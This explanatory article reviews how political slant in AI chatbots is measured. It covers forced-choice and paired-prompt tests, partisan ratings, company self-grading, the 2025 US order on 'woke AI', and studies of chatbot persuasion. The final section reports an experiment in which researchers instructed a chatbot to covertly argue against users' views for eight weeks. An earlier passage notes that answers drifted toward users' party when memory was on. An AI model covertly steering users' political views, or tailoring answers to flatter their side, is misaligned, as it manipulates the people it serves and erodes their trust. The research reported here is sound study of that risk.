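A technique can also suit one question and not another. Fisher and colleagues thought a direct answer was appropriate for opinion questions drawn from the UN's declaration of human rights. When they tested older models on these questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several sides 68.8 per cent of the time.

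### What different tests can detect

One way to measure slant is to give a model a political questionnaire written for people and require it to agree or disagree with each statement. This can make a slight preference look strong, because a model that leans only 55 to 45 towards "agree" may agree every time, much as the program described every cook as a woman.

Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) describes a test in which researchers told two models to name a single candidate, without hedging, in each of nearly 500 races in the 2026 midterm elections. Grok chose the Republican in 92 per cent of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT chose the Democrat in 97 per cent. OpenAI objected that the researchers had used a developer interface that doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

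In the other test, for the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a Princeton team had 160 people in five states put questions to their own ChatGPT accounts, with memory of past conversations on and off. Of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, only two recommended a candidate outright. The forced test shows which way a model leans when it has to choose, but it is a poor guide to how often the chatbot tells users how to vote.

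The Princeton team found a subtler slant. When memory was on, answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations on average, mainly through what they emphasised. The analysis is preliminary and the shift is small, but the shift resembles reflective neutrality. A test that uses a fresh account would miss it.

A second method is to send a model pairs of prompts that make the same request from opposing sides, such as asking for an essay defending each party's health policy. This detects unequal help, but not a lean that appears only when the user doesn't specify a side. It may also penalise honesty, since a model that reports stronger evidence for the better-supported side will look uneven.

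In the third method, people from both parties rate the answers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports such a study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, with 180,126 ratings from 10,007 Americans. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all of the 24 models favoured Democratic views. They considered Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Asking a model to be neutral reduced the perceived slant.

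Ratings measure how an answer seems, and a correct statement may seem slanted to someone whose party denies it. The agreement between parties makes the result harder to dismiss as Republican resentment, but it doesn't show whether the answers misrepresented anything. Hall told Schaul that people preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their party's views. This counts against Fisher and colleagues' claim, taken from other studies, that people prefer models that reinforce their own views.

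### Companies that grade their own models

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) criticises multiple-choice tests and uses open questions instead. The company wrote roughly 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions per topic that ranged from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking graded the answers from 0 (least biased) to 1 (most biased), checking for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason.

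The two GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower for bias than their predecessors, the worst of which, o3, had scored 0.138. Charged prompts produced moderate bias, and liberal ones had more effect than conservative ones. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most responses have nothing to do with politics. If one in twenty is political, up to 0.2 per cent of political responses could show such signs. That is still low, but the estimate depends on OpenAI's own definition of bias and grader. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) repeats the aim of neutrality without giving new scores.

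Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers in each pair were equally helpful, and separately whether answers mentioned opposing views or refused the request. On a subsample, its grades for even-handedness agreed with GPT-5's 92 per cent of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85 per cent of the time. Graders that agree can still share a bias, but to its credit, Anthropic published the prompts and reported that two competitors scored higher than its own models.

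The Washington Post's June 2026 test used questions from Westwood's study and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter then recorded whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The table includes The Decoder's figures for Claude.

| Developer | Anthropic's even-handedness score, 2025 | Washington Post's result, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% | Both sides in over 90% of answers |
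| xAI (Grok) | 96% | More often only left than only right |
| Anthropic | 94% and 95% | Only left in 43%, both sides in 57% |
| OpenAI | 89% | Only left in 80% |
| Meta | 66% | No result reported |

The Post tested newer models, so the columns aren't strictly comparable, but in both, Google did best and OpenAI did worse than Anthropic. Claude's results probably differ so much between the two because the methods differ. A model can write equally good essays for both sides on request and still mention only one side when it is limited to 30 words and not told which side to take. Anthropic replied that Claude normally has more room for context, and OpenAI and Google said they couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers. Anthropic's objection to the word limit is fair, though Gemini included both sides within it.

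Anthropic's later scores are higher. Its *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95 and 96 per cent for two models in April, and *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run website The Stochastic Parrot, reports 99 per cent for the Claude 5.5 models in October. The website also tested 36 prompt pairs of its own, using a judge from outside Anthropic, which found two Claude models even-handed on 34 to 36. Thirty-six pairs are too few to confirm the improvement, because a model with a true rate of 95 per cent would pass all of them about one time in six.

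Whether a chatbot seems neutral also depends on the country. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study of 148,000 texts that six models wrote about 107 Swedish political issues. Five of the models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok differed on migration, crime and gender. The models wrote essays and posts rather than 30-word answers, which may explain part of the contrast with the Post's results. Another reason may be that an answer that seems left-wing to Americans can be close to the centre in Sweden.

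### The American order on "woke AI"

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

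The order gave the government's budget office 120 days, until 20 November 2025, to tell agencies how to apply the principles. The guidance had to let vendors comply with the second principle partly by disclosing documents such as a model's system prompt, the instructions it receives before every conversation. Agencies then had 90 days to adopt procedures. New contracts must require the vendor to pay for removing a model if the agency cancels because the vendor broke the terms and did not fix the breach.

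Supporters of the order can point to real failures. The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers, and a model that would celebrate the achievements of every race except white people. It states that the government has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology. It doesn't restrict what private customers buy, and it gives vendors some latitude and lets them comply through disclosure. Westwood's study supports the complaint that most models lean left, since Democrats saw the slant too.

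Critics object that the order itself isn't neutral. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) notes that the order defines bias by the government's own position on contested issues. The only dogma it names is one its authors oppose, and its description of DEI includes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which researchers study empirically. A truthful answer about the résumé experiments on hiring could therefore satisfy the order's first principle but seem to violate its second. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Andrew Hall adds that the policy doesn't explain how to define or measure bias, or how to avoid sliding into censorship. Brookings warns that making models lean conservative to please officials would also lose the public's trust.

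The order may affect slant less than either side expects, because it prohibits only judgements that developers encode intentionally. An unplanned lean that comes from training text or graders' tastes would apparently be allowed. Brookings gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that all but Grok had changed little in response to the new politics in Washington. Companies do seem keener to advertise their neutrality, however. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic published its test while the administration was stepping up its campaign, although the company had been assessing its models for political bias since February of that year.

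### Eight weeks of hidden argument

A chatbot's political slant matters more if it changes users' minds. In an experiment described by the University of Washington, Democrats and Republicans made political decisions with help from a chatbot, and both groups leaned towards its side when it had a liberal or conservative bias. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports experiments with 19,145 people in which chatbots were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. However, these participants discussed politics with a chatbot because researchers had arranged it.

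Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could change people's political views in ordinary use. They built a chatbot, asked registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end, people in one of these groups each had a single conversation openly meant to change their minds.

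The hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point with the hidden arguments and by 21 with the open conversation. The confidence interval for the 1-point shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could easily be zero, though the hidden arguments' effect across all three questions was just statistically significant.

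This is partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of the treated group's conversations, and 40 per cent of that group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy. But rarity can't explain the whole result, because the instruction raised the share of people who saw at least one argument by 51 percentage points. If each of them had moved as much as people did in the open conversation, the average shift would have been about 0.18 standard deviations, more than five times what Velez and colleagues found. A passing remark seems to persuade much less than a sustained argument. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

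The comparison probably exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. In an earlier part of the study, a conversation about social media moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. If the open conversation's effect faded at the same rate, it would still be about six times the effect of the hidden arguments.

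Participants who received hidden arguments were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it. A company that pushed harder might persuade more people but would run a greater risk of losing users. However, Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company could also train a model to be more persuasive. Even a shift of 1 point could reverse an election otherwise won by 50.4 to 49.6 per cent, if it applied to all voters.

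The experiment tested a deliberate campaign on one little-discussed issue, whereas the slant in commercial chatbots is mostly milder and spread over many subjects. That slant may matter most to people who ask chatbots for political advice, since they have started the kind of sustained conversation in which chatbots are persuasive. Few people do this so far. In late September 2026, about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 per cent included a request for a voting recommendation.
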